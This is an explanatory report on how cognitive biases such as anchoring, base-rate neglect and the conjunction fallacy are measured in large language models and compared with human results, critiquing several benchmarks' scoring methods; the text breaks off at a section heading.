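# Cognitive biases of language models compared with human biases

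## What a cognitive bias is, and how a language model comes to give an answer

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated standard of correctness, such as logic, probability theory or the measured outcome. Someone whose guesses scatter evenly around the truth makes errors but has no bias, because the errors are not systematic. Psychologists have catalogued these biases in people for more than fifty years. A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Because it accepts questions in ordinary language, researchers can give it the tests that psychologists wrote for human volunteers.

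"Bias" also commonly refers to social bias, which means judging or treating people differently because of their race, gender, age or other group membership. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) discuss both kinds in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. This report covers only cognitive bias, because social bias raises questions of fairness that need their own treatment.

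### Heuristics and biases

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman contributed most to the modern catalogue of cognitive biases. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people judge probabilities using a few heuristics, shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easy judgement. They compared this to how people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This mostly works, since distant things do look blurrier, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. The errors come from the same rule that usually gives good answers, so their direction is predictable.

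Their engineer–lawyer problem shows how they established an error of judgement. Participants read short personality sketches and gave the probability that each one described an engineer. The researchers told them that the sketches came at random from a group of 100 professionals. For some participants the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, for others 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The normative standard, meaning the rule or fact that says what the unbiased answer would be, is Bayes' rule:

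odds of engineer after reading the sketch = (engineers ÷ lawyers in the group) × (how many times likelier the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer)

Participants may disagree about the second factor, but it should be the same on average in both conditions. The odds should therefore differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. If a sketch is three times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the right answers are 87.5% in the first condition and about 56% in the second. But the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. The researchers also wrote one sketch, of a man called Dick, to give no information about his profession. When participants had no sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, depending on the condition, but when they read Dick's sketch, they answered 50% in both.

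Tversky and Kahneman explained this finding by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how closely the sketch resembles their picture of an engineer. That resemblance does not depend on how many engineers there are. The finding is separate from this explanation, because Bayes' rule is enough to establish it without assuming anything about how the participants were thinking.

### Three kinds of standard

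Bayes' rule is one of the standards of logic and probability. These standards suit belief tasks, which ask what is true or likely, and they work best when the question includes every number the calculation needs.

In a preference task, there is often no correct choice, so researchers check whether choices are consistent across equivalent questions. Framing effects are changes in choice that result from a change in description alone. Kahneman (2002), in his Nobel lecture, listed them among the three main topics of his work with Tversky. Suppose a surgeon tells one patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation, and tells another that 10 of 100 die. Either patient may sensibly accept or refuse. But if most people accept under the first wording and refuse under the second, something other than the facts of the operation is affecting their choices. The weakness of this standard is that the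 two wordings may not be equivalent, since a surgeon who chooses to mention deaths may be hinting at something, and a patient can reasonably take the hint into account.

The third standard is the measured outcome. In a typical study of confidence, participants answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they are of each answer. Gigerenzer (1991) summarises the usual result in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*: people were right on about 80% of the answers they called 100% certain and about 75% of those they called 90% certain. Research on the planning fallacy similarly compares forecasts of how long a task will take with the time it takes. One bad forecast is little evidence of bias, which would appear as a tendency to err in the same direction across many forecasts.

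Some familiar biases do not fit neatly under any of the three. Confirmation bias, for example, usually refers to a fault in how someone looks for evidence, as in Peter Wason's rule-discovery task, and a one-sided search can still lead to the right answer.

Research on language models has not always kept these standards apart. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in a model as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed. Its benchmark does not fully fit this strict definition, because one part consists of opinion questions, which have no correct option. The score for that part depends on how often a model picks whichever option comes first. This is a valid consistency standard, but it shows that the order of the options matters when it should not, rather than that the answers are wrong.

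In the conference tutorial *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that studies of models often confuse cognitive effects with biases and overlook that an effect may be useful. One way to distinguish them is to call any change in answers that follows a change in the question an effect, and to call it a bias only if, by some standard, the answers should have stayed the same.

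### Gigerenzer's objection

A claim of bias depends on the standard used to judge the answers. If that standard does not fit the question as participants understood it, their departure from it may reflect the researcher's misreading rather than their own error. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued this since the 1980s, most often about the Linda problem from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judged whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 participants, 85% chose the second option, which cannot be the more probable one because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

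Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that this rule determines the correct answer only if "probable" means mathematical probability and "and" means the logical "and". In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean plausible, or reasonable to expect on present evidence. In the studies he cites, about 20 to 50% of participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. Under that interpretation, the two options exclude each other, so choosing the feminist bank teller does not break the rule. Gigerenzer calls standards that ignore how people interpret the words "content-blind".

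His more radical objection was that many statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so for them a question about one woman's job has no mathematically correct answer. This view suggested testing whether people make fewer errors when asked about counts instead of single cases. They do, often far fewer. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler had people rank the statements about Linda by probability, 91% broke the rule in one experiment and 83% in another. When he asked how many out of a given number of people like Linda fit each statement, the figures were 22% and 17%.

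The same thing happened with a medical problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly comes out positive in 5% of healthy people. Participants had to say how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. Among 1,000 people there will be about 1 true positive and 50 false ones, so the answer is roughly 2%. In a study by Cosmides and Tooby, reported by Gigerenzer, 12% of participants gave that answer with the original wording and 76% with a version in counts. The second version also said explicitly that the test never misses a case and that the people tested were a random sample, but the switch to counts seems to account for most of the improvement.

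The result of the engineer–lawyer problem also depends on how the problem is presented. Someone guessing professions on a television quiz would be wrong to rely on population figures, because the producers pick the guests. Participants may carry over the habit of ignoring such figures and give little weight to a researcher's mention of random selection. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues had participants draw the sketches blindly from an urn themselves, their judgements moved close to those given by Bayes' rule.

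Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that judgements of frequency also show large and systematic biases, and that most people do respect the disputed rule when it is obvious, for instance when they compare the chance of dying within a week with the chance of dying within a year. Gigerenzer's own table of results contains some of the best evidence for their side. One variant of the Linda problem dropped the word "probable" and asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Another variant blocked the exclusive reading by saying "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the narrower description as more probable. Each change removed roughly a third of the violations, so most remained. *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) also questions whether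 the meaning of "and" can explain the fallacy.

It seems that the 85% figure overstates the error and that misreading does not explain all of it. This would not trouble Gigerenzer much, because he wants a theory that predicts when the errors will vanish and does not claim that they always do.

His argument is weaker, to my reading of the evidence aside, where the standard is a measured outcome.

In two of his experiments, participants' average confidence was about 15 percentage points above their success rate, yet when he asked how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, their estimates were almost exact or slightly low. He concludes that confidence in one answer is different from success over many, and that a mismatch between them violates no law of probability. He may well be right, but anyone deciding whether to act on a statement made with 90% confidence still needs to know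 how often such statements turn out to be right.

### How a model's answer arises

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building every answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts in several stages.

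Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token in a very large collection of writing, and each prediction is given a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. The penalty depends on how well the predictions match the text, not on whether the text is true, so a popular misconception can shape the weights just as a fact can. The collection contains people's sound reasoning and their mistakes, along with textbooks that explain the mistakes.

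A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam sheet, instead of answering it. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on examples of requests paired with good responses.

Preference training then rewards responses that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly. In a common version, raters compare two responses to the same request, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting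 model. This stage increases approval, which mostly goes together with accuracy, but a rater who does not check a claim may reward a pleasant or confident mistake.

Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Developers train this mode largely by rewarding final answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Later tokens depend on the written steps, so a model can write out Bayes' rule, fill in the numbers and base its answer on the result. But the steps are also generated text, and they may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

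The software usually chooses each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much chance is involved. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at *T* = 1, they have about 84% and 16% at *T* = 0.5, and the likelier token's probability approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero. A single reply is therefore one draw from a distribution, and a claim about how a model answers a question is a claim about that distribution. The claim also applies to a particular input text, because instructions from the developer or earlier turns of the conversation can shift the probabilities.

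An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. The software that runs it, called the harness, checks the model's output for text in an agreed format, such as a command to run a program or search the web. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The information an agent has therefore depends partly on the harness. For example, if the harness never records the time, the text may contain no direct evidence of how long a step took.

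### What "the model is biased" can mean

In the modest sense, a language model has a cognitive bias if its answers depart from a stated standard in a regular way. The bias is human-like if people's answers to the same question depart in the same direction. Both definitions concern only the answers and do not imply that the model reaches them by the same process as people.

A model might pick the feminist bank teller for several reasons. Its weights may encode associations between descriptions and stereotypes, which would be at least loosely comparable to judging by resemblance. It may have learned "probable" from ordinary writing, where the word often means "plausible", in which case Gigerenzer's objection applies to the model as much as to a student. Or its training text may contain many similar puzzles in which people chose the longer, more detailed option. A correct answer is just as ambiguous,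 since the Linda problem and its solution appear in many books and articles, and a model could reproduce the solution without being able to apply the rule to a new case.

Huang and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a bias comes from a stable feature of the model's computation or from sensitivity to superficial features of the prompt. Rewording the question helps somewhat, because a pattern that persists across many rewordings is less likely to result from one particular wording. Finding out how the model reaches its answer requires other evidence, for instance from measuring its internal activity or changing its training.

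Saying that a model and a person share a process also requires an account of the person's process, and Gigerenzer argues that labels such as "representativeness" do not provide one. Researchers cite representativeness when people neglect the size of the groups in a problem, but they can cite anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting number, when people rely on those figures too heavily. Because researchers can explain either result afterward in this way, they cannot use the labels to predict which will occur, and they have little to compare a model's computation with.

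## How a bias is measured in a model's answers

Most tests for bias in a language model use two versions of one question. The control prompt and the treatment prompt differ only in the feature suspected of causing the bias, so a consistent difference between the answers suggests that the feature caused it. Psychologists usually give the two versions to different people, because someone who has answered one may remember it while reading the other. Researchers can give both to the same model because, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, they can clear its input between questions, so the first answer doesn't affect the second.

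### An anchoring test, step by step

Measuring a bias starts with an effect found in humans and a standard for judging the answers. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman had a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The wheel's number has no bearing on the United Nations, so the two groups should have given the same estimates on average. This standard tests consistency, so it can be applied without knowing the true percentage.

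The researcher then writes the prompts. In the simplest design, both prompts ask whether the true value is above or below a given number and then ask for an estimate, and only the number differs. Some studies instead compare an anchored prompt with one that has no anchor. The anchored prompt then contains an extra question as well as a number, and either could affect the estimate.

The anchors should suit the quantity being estimated, since 65 is extreme for some quantities and ordinary for others. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), first asked a calibration group for estimates without any anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, which made questions about different quantities comparable. *What have I just done?* repeats an example from their study, the length of the Mississippi, for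 which the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles.

A researcher can collect answers by giving the model each prompt many times at a temperature above zero. If the software shows the model's probabilities, the researcher can read those directly instead. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) takes the probabilities for a range of numerical answers, uses them to compute an average answer, and compares the averages under a low and a high anchor. This method uses the model's whole distribution over those numbers instead of a sample from it.

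The last step is to turn the difference into a score. Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index is

anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. In an invented example, a model gives a median answer of 110 after an anchor of 50, and 170 after an anchor of 250. The index is (170 − 110) ÷ (250 − 50) = 0.30, so the answers moved 30% of the distance between the anchors. The same formula gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36, for the people who watched the wheel.

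When the anchors are very far apart, researchers may prefer a version with logarithms, which compares ratios instead of differences. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses one. In the invented example, the logarithmic version gives (ln 170 − ln 110) ÷ (ln 250 − ln 50), or about 0.27.

### Thirty thousand tests from thirty pairs of templates

A single anchoring question may produce an odd result for reasons unrelated to anchoring, so researchers want many questions. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built a system for generating test questions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024, published at a conference in 2025). From a chart of 188 biases, they selected the 30 mentioned most often in publications on management, replacing five that were duplicates or that they could not test on a model.

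One test set has a control and a treatment template for each bias, both with gaps to fill in. In one of its anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who is setting a budget for promoting a new service package. In the control prompt, the model is asked what level to allocate and given eleven options from 0% to 100%. In the treatment prompt, it is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

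GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated 200 scenarios, eight for each of 25 industry groups, each consisting of a manager role and a decision. It also filled most of the gaps in the templates. Gaps that appeared in both templates received the same words to prevent unintended differences between the two prompts. Five tests for each combination of the 200 scenarios and 30 biases made 30,000 tests. Malberg and colleagues read 300 of them and found three (1%) with flaws that could affect the logic of the test. They then gave the tests to 20 models at temperature zero. Each model first reasoned freely, then extracted its chosen option in response to a second prompt.

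Their score works for all 30 biases:

*m* = *k* × (|*a*₁ − *y*₁| − |*a*₂ − *y*₂|) ÷ max(|*a*₁ − *y*₁|, |*a*₂ − *y*₂|)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the control and treatment answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are reference points on the answer scale, and *k* is +1 or −1 to allow for the order of the options. In most tests the formula reduces to *k* × (*a*₁ − *a*₂) ÷ max(*a*₁, *a*₂). The score runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if the answers changed in the direction of the human bias and negative if they changed in the opposite direction. In the test for status-quo bias, for example, a negative score means a preference for change.

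The size of the score is harder to interpret because it measures the change relative to the larger answer. With *k* = 1, a drop from 10% to 0% scores the maximum of 1, while a drop from 100% to 50% scores 0.5. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, and it is not an anchoring index.

Malberg and colleagues also included a "model" that picked options at random. Its average score was within about 0.02 of zero on the individual biases they report for it, as expected, because random changes go both ways and cancel out. But when they averaged the absolute scores, the random model reached 0.54, while the real models fell between 0.32 and 0.41. Averaging absolute scores therefore counts random variation as bias, so the model with the lowest score might just be the most consistent one. Only the signed average can distinguish bias from random variation.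 This matters for their comparison of bias with model size and general ability, which uses absolute scores.

Running many tests also does not help if the standard used to score them is wrong. In the loss-aversion test, the model chooses between a certain gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning *λa* or losing *a*. The gamble's average payoff is (*λ* − 1)*a* ÷ 2, which exceeds *a* only when *λ* is above 3. Malberg and colleagues require only that *λ* be above 2, yet describe the gamble as more profitable on average. At *λ* = 2.5 the gamble is worth 0.75*a* on average, so a model that takes the certain gain has chosen the higher average payoff, but the test would still score it as loss-averse.

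### Scoring against a fixed answer

Researchers can also decide in advance which option is the biased one and count how often a model picks it, instead of comparing two answers. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) did this for eight biases and 45 models in *The Bias is in the Details*. Computer scientists and psychologists wrote 220 scenario templates, 20 to 40 per bias, and a program filled each template in 25 ways from word lists and number ranges. They wrote the tests without using a language model, which avoids one weakness of the earlier benchmark, where GPT-4o was tested on questions it had generated.

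Each of the 5,500 scenarios had five versions with increasing amounts of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. Some models answered the whole set at several temperatures, bringing the total to 2,887,500 answers. The models replied in free text. A program searched each reply for wording close to each answer option and for approving or disapproving words near that wording. It recorded the option with the best combined score as the model's choice.

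Bridge-AI Lab's *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases* publicly ranks models by a bias resistance score, which is 1 minus the share of biased answers. A model that gives the biased answer in 30% of cases scores 0.70. Answers count as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and only biased answers lower the score, so a model can appear resistant by giving unrelated answers. The test also has no control prompt, so the score cannot distinguish a bias from a general tendency to choose one of the options.

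Scoring against a fixed answer also requires that answer to be correct. In one illustration, Knipper and colleagues describe an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other smart clothes, and ask which is the therapist. They count choosing the person in smart clothes as representativeness bias, because they consider either person equally likely. In the engineer–lawyer problem, people went wrong by neglecting the size of the groups. Here there is one person from each profession, so the prior odds in Bayes' rule are 1 and the answer should depend only on the clothes. If electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the choice scored as biased is correct. Many of the actual test items may be better than this one, but representativeness is one of the biases on which models did worst, and some of that result could come from the scoring.

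Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), used questions whose answers are less open to dispute. They took 937 yes/no questions from an existing collection, including navigation puzzles and puzzles about who is lying. They made an unbiased version of each and three versions that push the model towards a wrong answer, for instance by appealing to what most people think, for 3,748 questions in all. They measured bias by the loss of accuracy, which shows that the model got more answers wrong, not just that its answers changed.

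Huang and colleagues describe their benchmark, *CogBias*, as using ground-truth scoring too, but they use the term for several different things. The judgement questions, which come from Malberg and colleagues' data, use the model's own control answer as the reference. An answer counts as biased if it differs from the control answer by more than one 10-point step on a scale from 0% to 100%. This method is a good check of consistency, but it cannot establish that the control answer was true, or even that it was the better of the two.

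For comparisons of two texts, Huang and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count how often the model picks the first text. For opinion questions, they convert the share of answers that pick the first option, *p*, into a "position independence" score, 1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|. A model unaffected by position would score about 0.74, not 1 as they say, because the questions have two to five options and, by their own calculation, such a model would pick the first one 36.8% of the time. The raw share, compared with that 36.8% baseline, is easier to interpret than the score.

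| | Malberg and colleagues | Knipper and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | 30 | 8 | 4 families |
| Models | 20 | 45 | 3 |
| Origin of the tests | Human templates, filled mostly by GPT-4o | Human templates, filled by a program | 4 existing data sets |
| Amount | 30,000 pairs of prompts | 27,500 prompts per model and temperature | 3,000 pairs of judgement questions and 1,560 other items |
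| Reference | The model's control answer | An option classed as biased in advance | Differs by family |
| Score | −1 to 1, positive for the human direction | 0 to 1, higher for less bias | Shifts and percentages |

### Setting the result beside people

None of these three benchmarks includes a human baseline, which is how people score on the same or a closely matched test. A positive score reported by Malberg and colleagues means that the model's answers changed in the direction that earlier studies found in people. It does not show whether people would have changed their answers more or less than the model did.

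Figures from old experiments are a poor substitute for a new human sample. The 0.36 from the wheel of fortune and the 0.30 from the invented model are both anchoring indices, but the index depends on what respondents already know. Someone who knows the length of the Mississippi will give it after any anchor and score zero, even if anchors would strongly sway their guesses about unfamiliar rivers. Models are trained on a lot of text about the Mississippi, so a fair comparison needs questions on which the model is about as uncertain as the people are. Researchers can check this by first asking the model without an anchor, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did with their calibration group.

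Using the same wording for people and models also matters. If people fill in a blank line while a model chooses from eleven options, the task differs as well as the respondent, so a difference in their answers could come from either.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model's pretraining data may include a famous puzzle such as the Linda problem, along with its solution. This contamination can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. For example, a model may show an anchoring effect on the United Nations question because its pretraining data included the published human result.

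Some of the clearest measurements of contamination in psychological testing come from personality tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items accurately, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a score the researchers specified. *GenPT* (2026) found strong evidence that models which process images had been exposed to the pictures from classic projective tests, in which people tell a story about an ambiguous scene. Neither study shows that contamination produced or removed a cognitive bias, but the famous bias vignettes are at least as easy to find online as these test materials.

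The easiest way to control for memorization is to reword the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for models. Accuracy fell, and it fell most in the subjects whose questions were most exposed online. According to the study, rewording keeps a model from relying on word-for-word memory, but the model may also have learned the content from many scattered sources, which only new material can reveal. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore changes the content of the question too. It keeps the original United Nations question to check that the method works, then asks about Asian, South American or French-speaking countries, and moves both anchors while keeping the distance between them the same.

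*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes questions written specially for the test as the gold standard, but adds that a question which only swaps the names in a known puzzle may still count as contaminated, and that nobody has settled how much novelty is enough. People's performance on reasoning tasks also depends on prior exposure, so it would be unfair to demand total novelty only when testing models. A workable compromise is to give the model both the famous version and a new one with the same structure. If the bias appears only in the famous version, the model has probably learned about that experiment and doesn't have the bias itself.

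New questions can also end up in training data after they are published. Malberg and colleagues ask others not to train models on their published tests, but they cannot enforce this.

### Position, wording and refusals

Models often prefer an option because of its position. Huang and colleagues found that three models picked the first option in 77 to 79% of opinion questions, about twice the chance rate. When they asked models to compare two texts and then reversed the order, GPT-4o-mini chose by position in 30% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%. If a test always lists the biased option first, a position preference this large could be mistaken for almost any bias in the catalogue.

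Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their tests to guard against position effects. This balances the effect on average but leaves it as noise in each answer. Asking every question in both orders takes twice as many queries but lets the researcher measure the effect and subtract it. A model may also favor the label "A" regardless of its position, so the researcher can move the letters independently of the positions, or drop them and have the model write out its choice.

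The rest of the wording matters too. Knipper and colleagues found that average resistance to availability bias (judging something likely because an example comes easily to mind) rose from 0.722 with the barest prompts to 0.871 with more detailed ones. For overattribution (blaming someone's character for what their situation explains), extra detail lowered resistance from 0.667 to 0.523, although the paper's abstract gives a smaller drop, of up to 8.8%, which does not match these figures. These changes are as large as many differences between models. Their cause is not entirely clear, because some of the more detailed prompts also tell the model to be "objective" and "fair".

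*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) shows how much a model's answer can depend on the story used to pose a question. The study tested models on the trolley problem, a dilemma about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, and then on the same dilemma set in a plane crash. Most models answered the two inconsistently. A researcher who had used only one story would have reported a firm moral view that the answers to the other contradicted. Researchers usually control for this by writing several wordings of every item and reporting both the average result and how much the results vary between wordings.

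Refusals are a less obvious problem because they remove answers from the count. Malberg and colleagues found surprisingly low average bias in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but the model had failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests. Huang and colleagues similarly found a stereotype score close to zero on questions about social stereotypes, but models often declined to answer.

Suppose a model refuses 33 of 100 questions and gives the biased answer to 20 of the other 67. The bias rate is 30% among the answers it gave. If it had answered every question, the rate could have been anywhere from 20%, if none of the missing answers were biased, to 53%, if all of them were. Reporting the refusals separately, together with this range, is more honest than leaving them out. When Huang and colleagues could not find an answer in the expected format, they asked again up to three times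 with more room for reasoning, which recovers answers that were missing only because the software had cut them off.

### One model is not a crowd

When a researcher gives a model the same prompt 1,000 times, all the answers come from one distribution, as the *Theoretical and Methodological Framework* stresses, so they are not equivalent to answers from 1,000 participants. Raising the temperature does not change this. More samples give a more precise estimate of how this model answers this prompt under these settings, but they give no information about other prompts or other models, and nothing comparable to the variation between people.

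Treating each sampled answer from a model as a separate person makes tiny effects look certain. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a statistical framework for using models in research, cites evidence that model answers to psychology experiments produce more falsely significant findings than human answers. It recommends collecting at least some human responses and using the model's answers to extend that sample, not replace it.

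The same caution applies to large benchmarks. Knipper and colleagues' 2,500 prompts on confirmation bias come from only 20 templates, 125 from each. If answers to prompts from the same template correlate at 0.2 (an invented figure), the standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of prompts by 1 + 124 × 0.2 = 25.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 97 independent prompts. The template or scenario is therefore the appropriate unit of analysis, and an error margin based on the raw number of answers will be far too small.

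The studies by Malberg and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues both use temperature zero, at which a model gives its most likely answer almost every time. A model that gives the biased option a probability of 51% therefore looks the same as one that gives it 99%. Malberg and colleagues suggest reading these probabilities in future work.

### When the treatment prompt carries real information

The most damaging fault is a treatment prompt that gives the model a good reason to change its answer. Huang and colleagues print an example from data they took from Malberg and colleagues. The control prompt describes a company that plans to launch an environmentally friendly line of cleaning products and asks how likely the project is to succeed. The treatment prompt adds that another firm recently launched a similar line successfully and gained 25% in market share. A model counts as biased if it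 raises its estimate by more than one step, but the other firm's success is evidence, though weak, that such products sell. By Bayes' rule the estimate should rise somewhat, so a model that ignored this evidence would make the opposite mistake.

This criticism also applies to the anchoring test. A manager who reads "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might sensibly infer that figures near 87% are normal in this business. Gigerenzer similarly criticized experiments on people because participants respond to a question's implications as well as its literal meaning.

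Tversky and Kahneman dealt with this by letting a wheel choose the number in plain view. Researchers can similarly state in the prompt that the number is random, although the model may still treat it as a hint. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* offers a better control. It measures the anchoring index once with an irrelevant anchor and once with an informative one, then subtracts the first from the second to get what it calls source selectivity. A model with an index of 0.30 for both kinds of anchor has a selectivity of zero and is treating noise as evidence. A model with an index of 0.05 for the irrelevant anchor and 0.60 for the informative one is mostly doing what a sensible estimator should. Researchers who used only one kind of anchor could not reliably tell these two models apart, and might well rank the second as more biased.

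## Which human biases of judgement and choice appear in models

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic vignettes from the human literature to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 made several of the errors that people make, including the one in the Linda problem. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI models on puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among the earlier models, larger ones gave the quick wrong answer more often than smaller ones, perhaps because a model has to follow a puzzle before it can make the human mistake. The chat models of 2023 mostly answered correctly, hence the claim in the paper's title that the human-like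 biases "disappeared in ChatGPT".

Later benchmarks suggest that this conclusion was premature. Malberg and colleagues ran 30 tests on 20 models that were current in 2024. Every model showed significant bias on at least some of the tests, and most of the average scores were in the same direction as human bias. Hagendorff's puzzles have short solutions that anyone can check, whereas a manager setting a budget has no such solution to check against. More recent work suggests that bias also depends on whether a question asks what is true or which option to take.

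### Belief questions and preference questions

The main evidence comes from *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which put sixteen questions from the psychology literature to twelve models. Ten are belief tasks, with three on the neglect of sample size, two on overconfidence, and one each on base rates, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, confirmation bias and anchoring. The other six are preference tasks. Three of them come from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. The other three cover narrow framing (judging a choice in isolation from everything else one owns), ambiguity aversion (preferring known odds to unknown ones) and hyperbolic discounting (being more impatient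 about a delay that starts today than about the same delay starting later).

Bini and colleagues tested three models from each of four families: a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are not direct evidence about current models. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or other. For preferences, "rational" means consistent with expected utility theory, in which a person gives each possible level of wealth a value, weights the values by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest total.

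| Large model | Preference questions answered mostly like people (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The older and smaller models were less rational about beliefs and less human-like about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions rationally, and Claude 2 answered only one preference question the way people do. Across the families, the newer large models gave rational answers to belief questions about 41 percentage points more often than the older models, and human-like answers to preference questions about 27 points more often. Compared with the smaller models of their own generation, they gave rational answers to belief questions 24 points more often and to preference questions 33 points less often. They also gave human-like answers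 to preference questions about 22 points more often than the smaller models, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These figures rest on less evidence than thousands of answers would normally provide. On most questions, a large model gave the same kind of answer all 100 times, so the repeats add little. The preference results also depend on only six questions. The comparison by size is questionable for OpenAI's models because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4 but list no parameter count for it, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the MMLU exam.

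Memorization could produce the same split. All sixteen questions come from published work, much of it famous. Articles about a belief question usually explain the right answer, while articles about a preference question usually report what most people chose. A larger model that had memorized more of these articles would answer belief questions more rationally and preference questions more like people do, without any change in how it judges or chooses.

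One of the study's other experiments partly answers this worry, because it used newly generated data. The six models that could read images saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. The values followed the rule

*x*ₜ = *μ* + *ρx*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

where *ε*ₜ is random noise and *ρ* measures how much of each value carries over to the next. With *μ* = 0, *ρ* = 0.2 and a latest value of 50, the best forecast is 10. Someone who thinks that *ρ* is 0.6 will say 30. People overestimate *ρ* in this way, most of all when it is low. The three smaller models did too, but GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true *ρ* when they forecast one step ahead.

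However, the same three models overestimated *ρ* when they forecast five steps ahead, as people do. They overestimated it even one step ahead when the prompt told them the form of the equation, information that makes no difference to people's forecasts.

A matching experiment on preferences is less convincing. Each model looked at price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on a chart are good ones. Bini and colleagues report that this influence grew with model size, making the larger models more human-like. But the smaller models mostly invested less in such stocks. Adding up the coefficients shows that the larger GPT and Gemini models also invested slightly less in them. Only Claude 3 Opus invested more, as people do.

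### Telling a model to be rational

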